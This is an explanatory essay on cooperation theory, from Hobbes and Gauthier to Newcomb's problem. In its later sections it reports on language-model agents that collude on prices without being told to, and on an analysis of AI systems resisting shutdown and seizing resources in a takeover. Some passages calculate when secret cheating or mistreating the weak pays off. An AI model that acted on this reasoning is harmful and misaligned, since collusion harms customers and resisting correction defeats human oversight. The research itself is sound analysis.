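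Bystanders' motives for punishing affect whom an agent can safely mistreat. If they punish to uphold a norm, cheating anyone is risky. If they punish mainly because they fear being cheated next, an agent can lower the risk by choosing victims the bystanders consider unlike themselves and treating everyone else well.

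## Why it can pay to be disposed to cooperate

Retaliation, reputation and punishment give a selfish agent no reason to be honest when it can cheat unseen. Several philosophers have answered that an agent may still do better if it is disposed to be honest than if it judges each opportunity to cheat separately.

### Hobbes's Foole and Hume's knave

The classic statement of the problem is in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651; Standard Ebooks edition). After arguing that people must keep their covenants, or agreements, to live in peace, Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who accepts that breaking a covenant is unjust but asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable. The Foole argues that each man has to look after his own good, so it can't be against reason to break a covenant when he benefits by it. The most tempting breach is one that would put him beyond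 punishment, such as killing a king to take his throne.

Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other party has already kept his side of the agreement or where some power can enforce it. He argues that if an act foreseeably leads to a man's ruin, a lucky outcome doesn't make it reasonable. Where there is no government, nobody can survive without allies. A man who breaks his covenants, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to break them, can join or stay in an alliance only if its members misjudge him. He can't count on their mistakes to keep him safe. Hobbes argues similarly that rebelling to gain the throne is unreasonable, because a rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him.

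This works well against a Foole who announces his views. But Hobbes's Foole speaks in his heart and only sometimes aloud, and a silent Foole can consider how likely others are to notice a particular breach. Suppose the breach gains him 2 points, but exposure would lose him 2 points in every later round. With an average of nine more rounds, exposure would lose him 18 points, so the breach is worth the risk if the chance of exposure is below one in nine. If exposure meant death, the chance would have to be far smaller. Hobbes gives a selfish person good reason not to cheat often or carelessly, but no reason to pass up a breach that is almost certain to stay secret.

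In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described a "sensible knave" who agrees that society depends on respect for property and that honesty is usually the best policy. The knave is honest except when a dishonest act would add a lot to his fortune without doing much damage to society.

Hume admits that if the knave wants an answer, "it will be a little difficult to find any" that will convince him. A man who feels no reluctance at the thought of treachery has lost a considerable motive to be good, and Hume expects him to behave accordingly. Honest people value peace of mind and a clear conscience more than anything they could gain by cheating. They also often see knaves who intended to cheat in moderation meet a temptation they can't resist and permanently lose their reputations.

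Only the last point could worry the knave, and only if he doubts his self-control. Peace of mind gives Ben, who likes his neighbour, a reason to be glad of his character, but it doesn't give Ana a reason to water the garden once she has nothing to gain from it.

Shortly before he introduces the knave, however, Hume asks what disposition a man would choose if he could shape his own. He recommends benevolence because it is pleasant to feel and to look back on, and because it earns other people's goodwill, whereas they tend to resent success in the pursuit of money or power. Hume thinks people would wish to be generous but fall short because they don't feel that way.

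### An agent that keeps its agreements

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier answered the Foole by comparing two dispositions an agent could choose. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever best serves its own goals, given what it expects others to do. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with agents it believes are like itself, provided the arrangement is roughly fair and it expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. With anyone else, it acts like a straightforward maximiser, so known defectors can't exploit it.

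The difference matters when one party has to go first. Suppose the neighbour waters Ana's tomatoes in June in return for Ana's promise to water the neighbour's garden in July. By July the neighbour is about to move away, and nobody else knows about the promise. If Ana is a straightforward maximiser, she won't keep it. If the neighbour had foreseen this in June, she wouldn't have watered the tomatoes. It makes sense for her to help Ana only if Ana would keep her promise in July even with nothing further to gain.

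Gauthier took this idea from Hobbes's reply about allies. *Morals by Convention*, a study of his theory, explains that he follows Hobbes in asking whether it is reasonable to be disposed to keep an agreement, rather than whether it is reasonable to keep it. The disposition benefits the agent because others accept the agent into arrangements they would otherwise keep closed. According to Mintoff, this requires that enough other people are disposed to cooperate and that everyone knows enough about each other's dispositions.

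In an early version of the theory, Gauthier wrote as if people could see each other's dispositions perfectly. This may be nearly true of programs that can read each other's code, but not of people. After the philosopher Derek Parfit raised the problem, Gauthier assumed only that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly accurately but not with certainty.

### How accurately people must judge each other

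Gauthier worked out how accurately players must recognise each other's dispositions for constrained maximisers to benefit from theirs. In his main example, each player gets 1/3 if neither cooperates and 2/3 if both do. A player who exploits a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward maximiser, who then exploits her.

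With probability r, a constrained maximiser meets one of her own kind. She then has a chance p of gaining 1/3 over what she would get without cooperation. With probability 1 − r, she meets a straightforward maximiser and has a chance q of losing 1/3. Her average gain is therefore (rp − (1 − r)q)/3. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 when he meets a constrained maximiser and exploits her, so his average gain is 2rq/3. The constrained maximiser does better if

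rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq,

which rearranges to

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited by a straightforward maximiser. If only a tenth are, they must be more than eleven times as likely. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where a player loses less from being exploited relative to what she gains from cooperation.

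| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q needed with Gauthier's payoffs | p/q needed with 5, 3, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

In both games, the ratio must be above 2 however common constrained maximisers are, because exploiting someone gains a player twice as much as cooperating with her. When constrained maximisers are very rare, no realistic level of accuracy is enough. A single constrained maximiser among straightforward ones gains nothing, since she has nobody to cooperate with. A population of straightforward maximisers could therefore stay as it is, even if changing together would make everyone better off.

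Critics have questioned the calculation's assumptions. Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* examines two arguments that Gauthier contrasts. The first resembles the argument for defecting in a single round: whatever others do, a straightforward maximiser gets at least as much as a constrained one, so it is better to be straightforward. Gauthier rejects this argument because what others do depends on which kind of agent they think they are dealing with. He endorses the second argument, which takes this into account.

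But Gauthier's argument takes other people's dispositions as given. Franssen (1994) refined Gauthier's model in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* and concluded that the argument arguably works only for a single actor entering a population that follows simple rules. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on those choices, so nobody can know r before deciding.

The reasoning also seems to support a less kind disposition than the one Gauthier had in mind. Like tit for tat, a constrained maximiser doesn't exploit someone who always cooperates, but a more selective agent would, because she cooperates only with partners who would otherwise refuse to cooperate with her. In later models where different kinds of cooperator competed, these selective agents exploited the more tolerant ones and replaced constrained maximisers.

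### Emotions that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions make a disposition to cooperate visible. A person who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody is watching, which makes her a good partner. Others can often recognize such a person because blushing, facial expressions and tone of voice are partly outside conscious control. If these signs were easy to fake, cheats would copy them and people would learn to ignore them.

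Brian Tomasik makes a similar point in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). People often feel grateful or loyal even when they have nothing obvious left to gain, and he describes these emotions as a way to make credible commitments.

Frank also thought a good reputation could be evidence of real honesty. The reward for cheating usually comes at once and the loss of reputation later, so a person who is honest only out of calculation will sometimes give in to temptation. Guilt also comes at once, which helps an honest person resist. Hume's knave, who means to cheat in moderation and then goes too far, has no such guilt to restrain him.

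Frank didn't expect everybody to become honest, because it takes effort to check whether a partner is trustworthy. Suppose checking is always accurate but lowers the checker's payoff by half a point. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an honest player who checks finds an honest partner and ends up with 2.5. If she doesn't check and a share h of the population is honest, she averages 3h, so checking is better when h is below 5/6. Above that, honest players stop checking, so cheats do well and become more common. Below it, honest players check, and cheats can only deal with each other, for 1 point each. The population should settle at about five honest people to every cheat.

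Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested in 1993 whether people can tell who will cooperate. Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour. Each then played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, choosing in private, and predicted what each would do. Players cooperated about 74% of the time. Their predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time, and their predictions of defection were right 57% of the time, compared with the 26% expected from guessing.

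This supports Frank's claim that people can judge strangers better than chance, but it doesn't show that they can do so well enough for honesty to be in their interest. The figures imply that players expected cooperation from about 89% of the people who cooperated, but also from about 60% of those who defected. If constrained maximisers judged each other this well, two of them would recognise each other about 79% of the time, so p/q would be about 1.3. Gauthier's formula requires a ratio of about 2.4 when 74% of the population cooperates. On his payoffs, the cooperators would average 0.48 and the defectors 0.63.

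The comparison is rough, because some players probably defected only because they expected their partner to, and would have cooperated with someone they trusted more. Outside the laboratory, people can also watch each other for longer than half an hour, ask others about them, and refuse to deal with anyone they aren't sure about.

### Is it better just to appear trustworthy?

A selfish agent would do best if it looked like a constrained maximiser but cheated. Suppose constrained maximisers always recognise each other and get 3 in every deal. A pretender that fools half of them gets 5 in half of its deals and 1 in the rest, which also averages 3. If it fools more than half, it does better than they do.

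*Morals by Convention* notes that an agent may pretend to be disposed to cooperate, and that Gauthier relies on translucency to deal with this. But translucency is an assumption about how well people can hide their intentions. If pretenders improve faster than the people judging them, q rises and the disposition is no longer advantageous. Frank argues that for most people, the easiest way to look honest is to be honest. That may be true of people who blush when they lie, but an agent that can control every sign it gives has no such reason to be honest.

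### Cooperating without looking

An agent can also reveal its disposition by how it decides. People tend to trust a friend who agrees to help at once more than one who first asks how long it will take. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak explained this with a model in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). In their model, one player can find out how tempting it is to defect before deciding whether to cooperate. Her partner sees whether she looked and whether she cooperated, and then decides whether to continue the relationship.

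Suppose cooperating earns her 1 point a round. Defecting has a 90% chance of earning her 2 points and a 10% chance of earning her 30, but her partner would then leave and she would get nothing more. At δ = 0.9, a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10 points to her. If she looks at the temptation before choosing, she will therefore cooperate when it is 2 and defect when it is 30.

Her partner gets 1 point when she cooperates but loses 20 when she defects. If he stayed with a partner who looks, he would average −1.1 points a round (0.9 − 2), so he does better to leave as soon as he sees her look. Her best plan if she looks is therefore to defect at once, which earns her an average of 4.8 points, compared with 10 if she never looks. She does better not to look, even though she will sometimes cooperate when defecting would have earned her 30.

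The result depends on the stakes. If the largest temptation were 8, she would cooperate even after looking, so her partner would have no reason to mind her looking. If he lost only 5 points when she defected, he would average 0.4 points a round with a partner who looks, so he would do better to stay with her even if she looked. Cooperating without looking is worthwhile when the temptation to defect is occasionally greater than the whole value of the relationship and defecting at those times would seriously harm the partner.

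The model gives a self-interested reason not to be a sensible knave, since the knave has to look to find his exceptions. Experiments on how observers judge motives suggest that people do consider whether someone looked. But in the model the partner always sees whether a player looks, and a player who could look in secret would gain by doing so.

### Can a rational disposition lead to irrational acts?

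Even if the disposition pays, a constrained maximiser will face situations in which her partner has already cooperated, nobody will find out what she does, and she can get 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. Is it rational for her to settle for 3?

Gauthier argues, in MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, that it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate because it brings the most utility one can practically get from dealing with similar people, and that once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. He holds that people would gain by believing they should keep their agreements and, as Darwall explains, that the theory people gain by accepting is also the correct theory of rational conduct.

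Parfit (2001) points out how far this departs from the usual theory of self-interest, on which an act is rational if it has the best expected result for the agent. Gauthier holds that agents should try to benefit themselves through their dispositions rather than their acts, so an act can be rational even if the agent knows it will be worse for her.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) had already described a case that counts against this. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him completely irrational. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It was rational to take the drug, but the man's behaviour under its influence is still irrational. In the same way, it might be rational to become a constrained maximiser and yet irrational to act like one.

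Timing makes the problem worse. Ana gains by being a constrained maximiser before her partner chooses, but once he has cooperated, she would gain by becoming a straightforward maximiser. If a rational act is one that expresses the best disposition to have, Gauthier needs to explain why that is the disposition that was best before her partner's move rather than the one that is best after it.

Parfit seems right about the individual act. His objection doesn't affect the claim that agents disposed to cooperate can do better, but it suggests that some agents can't have that disposition. An agent that reconsiders at every step and always chooses the most profitable act will defect at the last moment, and a partner who can predict this won't cooperate with it. To do better, the agent needs something that makes it keep its agreement.

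Emotions could do that by changing what the agent prefers. If Ana would feel so guilty about cheating a cooperator that it took away more than 2 points of her gain, defecting would be worth less than 3 to her, and she would prefer to cooperate for 3. Keeping her word would then be her best act and would no longer conflict with her disposition. She would be keeping it partly because she minds cheating people, so it can be in a selfish person's interest to become less selfish.

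### Cheating in secret

In a Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion from practical considerations. He advises groups to help others with different values when this requires little sacrifice, unless the others are uncooperative. Most of his strongest reasons, such as reputation and repeated dealings, apply only if others can see who cooperated. He therefore asks whether a group may work against others' values as long as nobody finds out.

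He answers that it shouldn't, because a single slip could ruin its reputation and people may give away a deception without realising it. He thinks it is best to be someone who really wants to help. He treats this as a less strict rule than those against lying and stealing. A group needn't always cooperate, but if it doesn't, it shouldn't go out of its way to hide that.

Tomasik admits that his advice may sound suboptimal and may involve "a little bit of faith". In its defence, he asks why ideas such as karma and the Golden Rule would be so widespread if they were a bad policy for social success. This is weak evidence, because people benefit when others follow the Golden Rule and so have reason to teach it whether or not they would gain from following it.

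The risk of exposure is a better argument, but its strength depends on how well a cheat can judge that risk. If a knave cheats only when he thinks the chance of exposure is 5%, and he is right, the chance that somebody catches him at least once in 20 attempts is 64%. He still comes out ahead, because with the earlier figures each breach gains him 2 points and loses him an average of 0.9. But if the true chance is 15%, each breach loses him an average of 2.7 points, which is more than he gains. Tomasik's advice is good for people who underestimate their chances of getting caught, and a person who has got away with cheating several times may be especially likely to underestimate them.

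## Partners who cannot retaliate

A cheat has to worry about exposure only if somebody can act on it. Retaliation works because the partner can stop cooperating, and reputation works because third parties can refuse help. A disposition to keep agreements is useful because it brings offers from people who would otherwise stay away. If Ana's neighbour were too ill to water anyone's tomatoes and had no friends on the street, Ana would gain nothing by watering the neighbour's garden, even if they lived side by side for another thirty years.

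### Hobbes and Hume on the weak

Hobbes based his argument on the assumption that people are roughly equal. In *Leviathan*, he observes that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger, so everyone has reason to fear everyone else and stands to gain from peace. He also held that if one man had irresistible power, there would be no reason why that man shouldn't rule everybody else as he saw fit.

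Hume considers this case in the same *Enquiry* that contains the sensible knave. He imagines rational creatures who live among people but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as people let them. The philosopher Annette Baier notes in *Hume on Resentment* that they could still obey, give things up and resent their position. People would have no selfish reason to follow rules when dealing with them, even though the creatures could follow rules as well as anyone.

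Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. He added that Europeans' superior power had tempted them to think the same of Native Americans, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He thought women often did better because they could win over individual men and break up the male alliance that kept women down.

*Contractarian* theories, which derive moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to for their mutual advantage, have the same gap. The standard objection is that such an agreement excludes animals, future people and people with severe disabilities, who may have little to offer and can't punish anyone for ignoring them. Martha Nussbaum raises this objection for animals and disabled people in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Gauthier accepted much of it, writing in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities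 fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit.

Some contractarians reply that the weak have allies. Parents won't accept rules that leave their disabled child unprotected, and people who love animals can bargain for laws against cruelty. This is true, but such allies protect the weak only as far as somebody with bargaining power happens to care about them, so dogs get more protection than rats.

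Anyone can become disabled through illness, accident or age, so self-interested people might also want protections for disabled people as a form of insurance. But this reason does not extend to people disabled from birth or to animals such as chickens, because no one is at risk of becoming either.

As for future people, Gauthier pointed out that generations overlap. Today's adults will depend on today's children, who will depend on children not yet born, so a chain of mutual benefit connects people who will never meet. But the chain does little to prevent long-delayed harms. If a buried poison will start to leak in 300 years, no generation before then loses anything by leaving it in the ground.

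Other philosophers change the conditions under which people agree. John Rawls asked what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, so that nobody could bargain from strength. Such an agreement can protect the weak, but a strong person who does know his position may gain nothing by keeping it.

### How useful the weaker side has to be

A party that can't retaliate may still be safe if its cooperation is worth having. Suppose a strong party gets 3 points a round by cooperating with a weak one. It could instead seize everything the weak party has, which would end the relationship. It would get 5 points once for the seizure, then V points a round on its own.

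At δ = 0.9, the strong party can expect nine more rounds after this one. Cooperation is worth 30 points in total and seizure is worth 5 + 9V. The strong party therefore does at least as well by cooperating if

5 + 9V ≤ 30,

so V can be at most about 2.78. For any δ, the condition is

V ≤ 3 − 2(1 − δ)/δ.

This is the grim trigger calculation again, with V in place of the 1 point that each player got from mutual defection.

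| δ | Highest V at which the strong party cooperates | Least the weak party must add per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 2.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 2.98 | 0.02 |

A patient strong party will spare a partner who adds only a little. But if V is 3 or more, no δ is high enough, and when V is above 3 a longer future makes seizure more attractive, because the strong party has more rounds in which to enjoy doing better alone. (Some philosophers argue that even then it should spare the weak, because it might be in a simulation or because other agents predict its conduct.)

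The weak party may have ways to protect itself. Suppose V is 2.9, slightly too high for the weak party to be safe at δ = 0.9. If another trading partner would respond to the seizure by withdrawing business worth half a point a round, V falls to 2.4 and cooperation is again the better choice for the strong party. Cooperation would also be the better choice, even with V at 2.9, if the weak party could destroy enough of its goods in time to reduce the gain from seizing them from 5 points to 3.

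The weak party can stop being useful, though. If both sides can see that V will pass 2.78 in ten years, the weak party knows roughly when the strong one will turn on it. It then has reason to act first if it can, like a player who knows which round is the last.

### Rights for AI as a basis for trade

Advanced AI could make humanity the weak party. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights that corporations have, so that both sides benefit from cooperating. Their proposal concerns systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people and whose goals differ from what people want.

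Under current law, such a system would be its developer's property. The developer would have reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist, since it couldn't achieve its goals otherwise. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both sides stay peaceful, each gets 3,000 points, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing.

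A treaty against attacking wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that it would help much to give AI systems only a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Such a right transfers value from humans to AIs. An AI will prefer working for humans to attacking them only if it gets more than 1,000 points, and humans will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met with 5,000 points to divide but not with 3,999, because giving the AI even 1,000 would leave humans with 2,999. Humans would also gain by withdrawing the right later, so the AI would have little reason to rely on it.

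Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damage, one of them might trade a vaccine design for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce a deal of that size. In the model, each trade brings each side 3 points, while an attack brings 5,000 once and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than an attack would have brought.

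This sum leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed, but that holds only if δ, the discount factor from one trade to the next, is high enough. Even an endless series of trades is worth at most 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, the total never exceeds 3,000. An economy with millions of trades a day would easily meet the condition, but a single system that made three trades a day and expected to be obsolete within a year would not.

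Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, since a side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing. If lasting trade is worth X points to each side, an AI does better by trading only if it thinks the chance of humans staying peaceful is at least 1,000/(X − 4,000). That threshold is 91% if X is 5,100 and 17% if X is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, partly to reduce this kind of doubt. Humans could force a weak AI to work for them, so paying it instead would be evidence that they meant to keep trading when it was stronger.

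Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but in both cases neither side could easily have got rid of the other.

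### When AI no longer needs people

Trade protects people only while they have something to sell. If AI systems could do all useful work more cheaply themselves, or take whatever they needed, then V in the earlier example would reach 3 and cooperation would no longer be to their advantage.

Salib and Goldstein accept this, but they think that point may be further off than many expect because of *comparative advantage*. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays a slower accountant $300 to do them, because doing them herself would lose her $500 of legal work. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, however good it was at maintenance, and save its chips for work it valued more.

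The danger to people depends partly on which resource the AI is short of, because people can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

The same difficulty applies to the land, water and materials people use, as well as to energy. An AI that seized these would have more to work with afterwards, which raises V. Comparative advantage explains why the lawyer does better to hire the accountant than to do her own taxes, but not why she does better to hire the accountant than to take the accountant's house. On this account, people are safe only if their work is worth more to the AI than the resources that keep them alive. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but people kept far fewer of them once their work was worth less than their upkeep.

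Because war destroys resources, even people who aren't useful to an AI have some protection. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between humans and an AI in which each side is equally likely to win and 20% of all resources are destroyed. Each side expects to end up with 40%, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning were 95%, it would expect 76% from war and humans would expect 4%, so a settlement that both prefer to war would leave humans with between 4% and 24%. If the AI could also win without destroying anything, it would expect 95%, and humans could get no more than 5%.

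Salib and Goldstein suggest shutdown systems that would work at least some of the time, or a mechanism that would cripple advanced chip production after an attack, so that AIs would still have a lot to lose from war. They also worry that an AI could grow rich through trade and then become strong enough to stop trading. They would therefore deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves, and make AIs' other rights conditional on, for example, not buying weapons.

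Salib and Goldstein conclude that where these rights make any difference, they are more likely to reduce the risk of catastrophe than to increase it. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly attack. If developers could usually control such systems by other means, granting rights would make the systems more powerful without preventing a war. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that rights can help only while AI systems are strong enough to threaten people but still need them.

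### Cooperation at other people's expense

Cooperation can also harm people outside it. Tanya and Cinque do better if they both stay silent, but this doesn't help the bank they robbed. Similarly, two competing shops can each gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep their prices high. Their customers then pay more, and they can't retaliate by shopping elsewhere if there are no other shops.

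Many firms now leave their pricing to software. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied programs that used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each choice will earn in the long run. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They sustained the high prices by punishing deviations for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation, a more forgiving strategy than grim trigger.

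Some economists doubted that this would happen in real markets, because such programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two models set prices for competing firms and told them to maximise long-term profit. Each model saw both firms' past prices and its own sales. The instructions didn't mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a program, and the models could communicate only through their prices.

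Prices quickly settled well above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a single monopolist would have. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could sell more units, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

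The models' written reasoning often mentioned avoiding price wars, particularly under the instructions that led to higher prices. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced the model's text with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. When a rival charged a low price, the models also tended to charge less for several periods, though this response faded over time. This fits the theory of repeated games well. The models held back from cutting prices partly because of the expected retaliation, and they retaliated when a rival did cut.

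Players can retaliate only if they can tell what the other has done, so the information a pricing agent receives should matter. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheaper firm gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs end up charging close to cost in this market. Language models kept prices high against each other when they chose a price every period and saw both firms' recent prices. They moved towards the competitive price when they worked from summaries of past results and chose, every 25 periods, how likely they were to charge each price. The two setups differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the information alone contributed.

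Customers can lose out even when the sellers barely cooperate. When Bichler and colleagues mixed different kinds of language-model agent, one sometimes held its price high while the other learned to charge a little less and take the customers. The first occasionally cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost throughout.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that studies have typically used identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. But real agents may have more ways to coordinate. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, an informal forum post, reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels in a simulated market without being told to collude. Firms at different levels of a market can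 also learn to exploit the same customers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants.

Customers, like animals, often depend on stronger allies, in this case competition authorities. Suppose high prices earn each seller 2 extra points a round and an authority has a 5% chance per round of catching them. A fine of more than 40 points then makes high prices unprofitable. But the law against price-fixing mainly prohibits agreements, and the models in Fish and colleagues' experiments never made one. An inspector who read their instructions would have found only a request to maximise long-term profit. Bichler and colleagues conclude that authorities will have to examine the models and their instructions, and also how firms deploy their pricing agents, including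 what information the agents see.

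## Cooperation through similarity and mutual prediction

In a true one-shot game, nobody can respond to what an agent has done. But the argument for defecting in a single round assumed that p, the chance of the other player cooperating, stays the same whatever the player chooses. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this assumption fails when two players are very alike, or when one can predict the other. They conclude that cooperating can be rational even with a stranger the player will never hear from again.

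### Playing against a copy

Suppose a machine makes an exact copy of a player overnight, and in the morning the two play one round of the prisoner's dilemma from identical, separate rooms. Neither cares about the other's payoff. If their brains work deterministically, they will make the same choice, so each will get 3 points if the player cooperates and 1 point if she defects. This is true even though she can't influence her copy and, whatever it does, she gets more by defecting.

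In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter extended this reasoning to people who are not copies. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a simplified version of the game Hofstadter ran with friends and colleagues. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply "C" or "D" without consulting each other. Each C pays every other participant $2, and each D pays its sender $5. Hofstadter tells them in the letter that he chose them all for their skill in reasoning about such puzzles. A participant gets $5 more by sending D, whatever the others do. But everyone gets only $5 if all twenty send D, compared with $38 if all send C.

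Hofstadter compared the participants in his prisoner's dilemma to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer instead of choosing it. He argued that if the dilemma has a rational answer, all good reasoners will find the same one. Each participant can therefore ignore the cases in which their choices differ, and should cooperate because everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. He called this *superrationality*.

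*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces a similar argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and notes that it is controversial. A defender of defection can agree that all good reasoners reach the same answer but insist that the answer is to defect. The two sides disagree about whether a player may treat her own choice as settling what the others do when she has no effect on them.

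### Causal and evidential reasoning

*Causal decision theory* is the view that one should choose an act for its effects. A player's choice has no effect on her copy in another room, so on this view she should defect. *Evidential decision theory* is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Her cooperating would be evidence that her copy had cooperated too, so on this view she should cooperate.

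The players needn't be exact copies. Suppose the other player matches her choice with probability a. If she cooperates, she expects 3a. If she defects, she gets 1 when he matches her and 5 when he doesn't, so she expects a + 5(1 − a), or 5 − 4a. Evidential reasoning favours cooperation when

3a > 5 − 4a,

which means that a must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

| Chance that he matches her choice (a) | She expects from cooperating | She expects from defecting |
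|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

For other payoffs, the condition is a/(1 − a) > (T − S)/(R − P).

Philosophers have debated the same question since 1969, when Robert Nozick introduced *Newcomb's problem*. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the second, yet most people who take only the second receive $1 million. Evidential theorists think this shows that taking one box is rational. Causal theorists answer that the choice cannot change what is already in the box, and that each of those people could have had $1,000 more by taking both. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured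 taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

A common objection to evidential decision theory is that people shouldn't act just to get good news. In an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene, and from 11% to 8% among people without it, so everyone should chew. But chewing is a sign of having the gene, so evidential reasoning seems to favour abstaining.

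Evidential theorists reply that the gene presumably works by making people want gum, so someone who already knows whether she wants it learns little more about her genes from what she decides after reading the study. This seems right for genes, but it doesn't apply to the case of the copy. A player who knows all her inclinations may still not know what she will conclude, and her copy will reach the same conclusion.

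### How much a choice reveals about others

Most opponents are not copies of the player. The evidential argument then depends on how much more likely her opponent is to cooperate if she does, so it isn't enough that most opponents cooperate. Let x be the chance that he cooperates given that she does, and y the chance given that she defects. She expects 3x from cooperating and 1 + 4y from defecting. In Dal Bó's one-shot games, about 9% of experienced players cooperated. If she knew this and took y to be 9%, x would have to be above 45% for cooperation to look better. After seeing the choices of many other people, she can hardly learn that much from her own.

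Hofstadter's letter game is less demanding because it has more players. Sending C loses a participant $5, and each C from another player earns her $2. Sending C therefore has the higher expected payoff only if her choice raises the number of cooperators she expects among the other 19 by more than 2.5, or about 13 percentage points in each player's probability of cooperating.

Information can destroy even a strong correlation. Oesterheld imagines that a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly tells a participant, just before she posts her reply, that 18 of the other 19 will send D. Her own choice then gives her no further evidence about theirs, so even an evidential reasoner sends D. She would also send D if told that all the others would cooperate. Each participant gains by using the information, but all end up worse off than if nobody had received it.

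One proposed remedy is to be *updateless*, which means following the policy one would have committed to before hearing the news. An updateless participant sends C no matter what the postal worker tells her. If the others reason as she does, they send C too, so the postal worker has no bad news to give.

Causal theorists can accept a narrower version of this. An agent who learns that a machine will copy her tonight can bind herself today to cooperate, which will cause all her copies to cooperate tomorrow. Like Gauthier's agents, she gains from a disposition she acquires in advance. But if the copies already exist, she cannot influence them, so causal theorists see no reason for her to cooperate.

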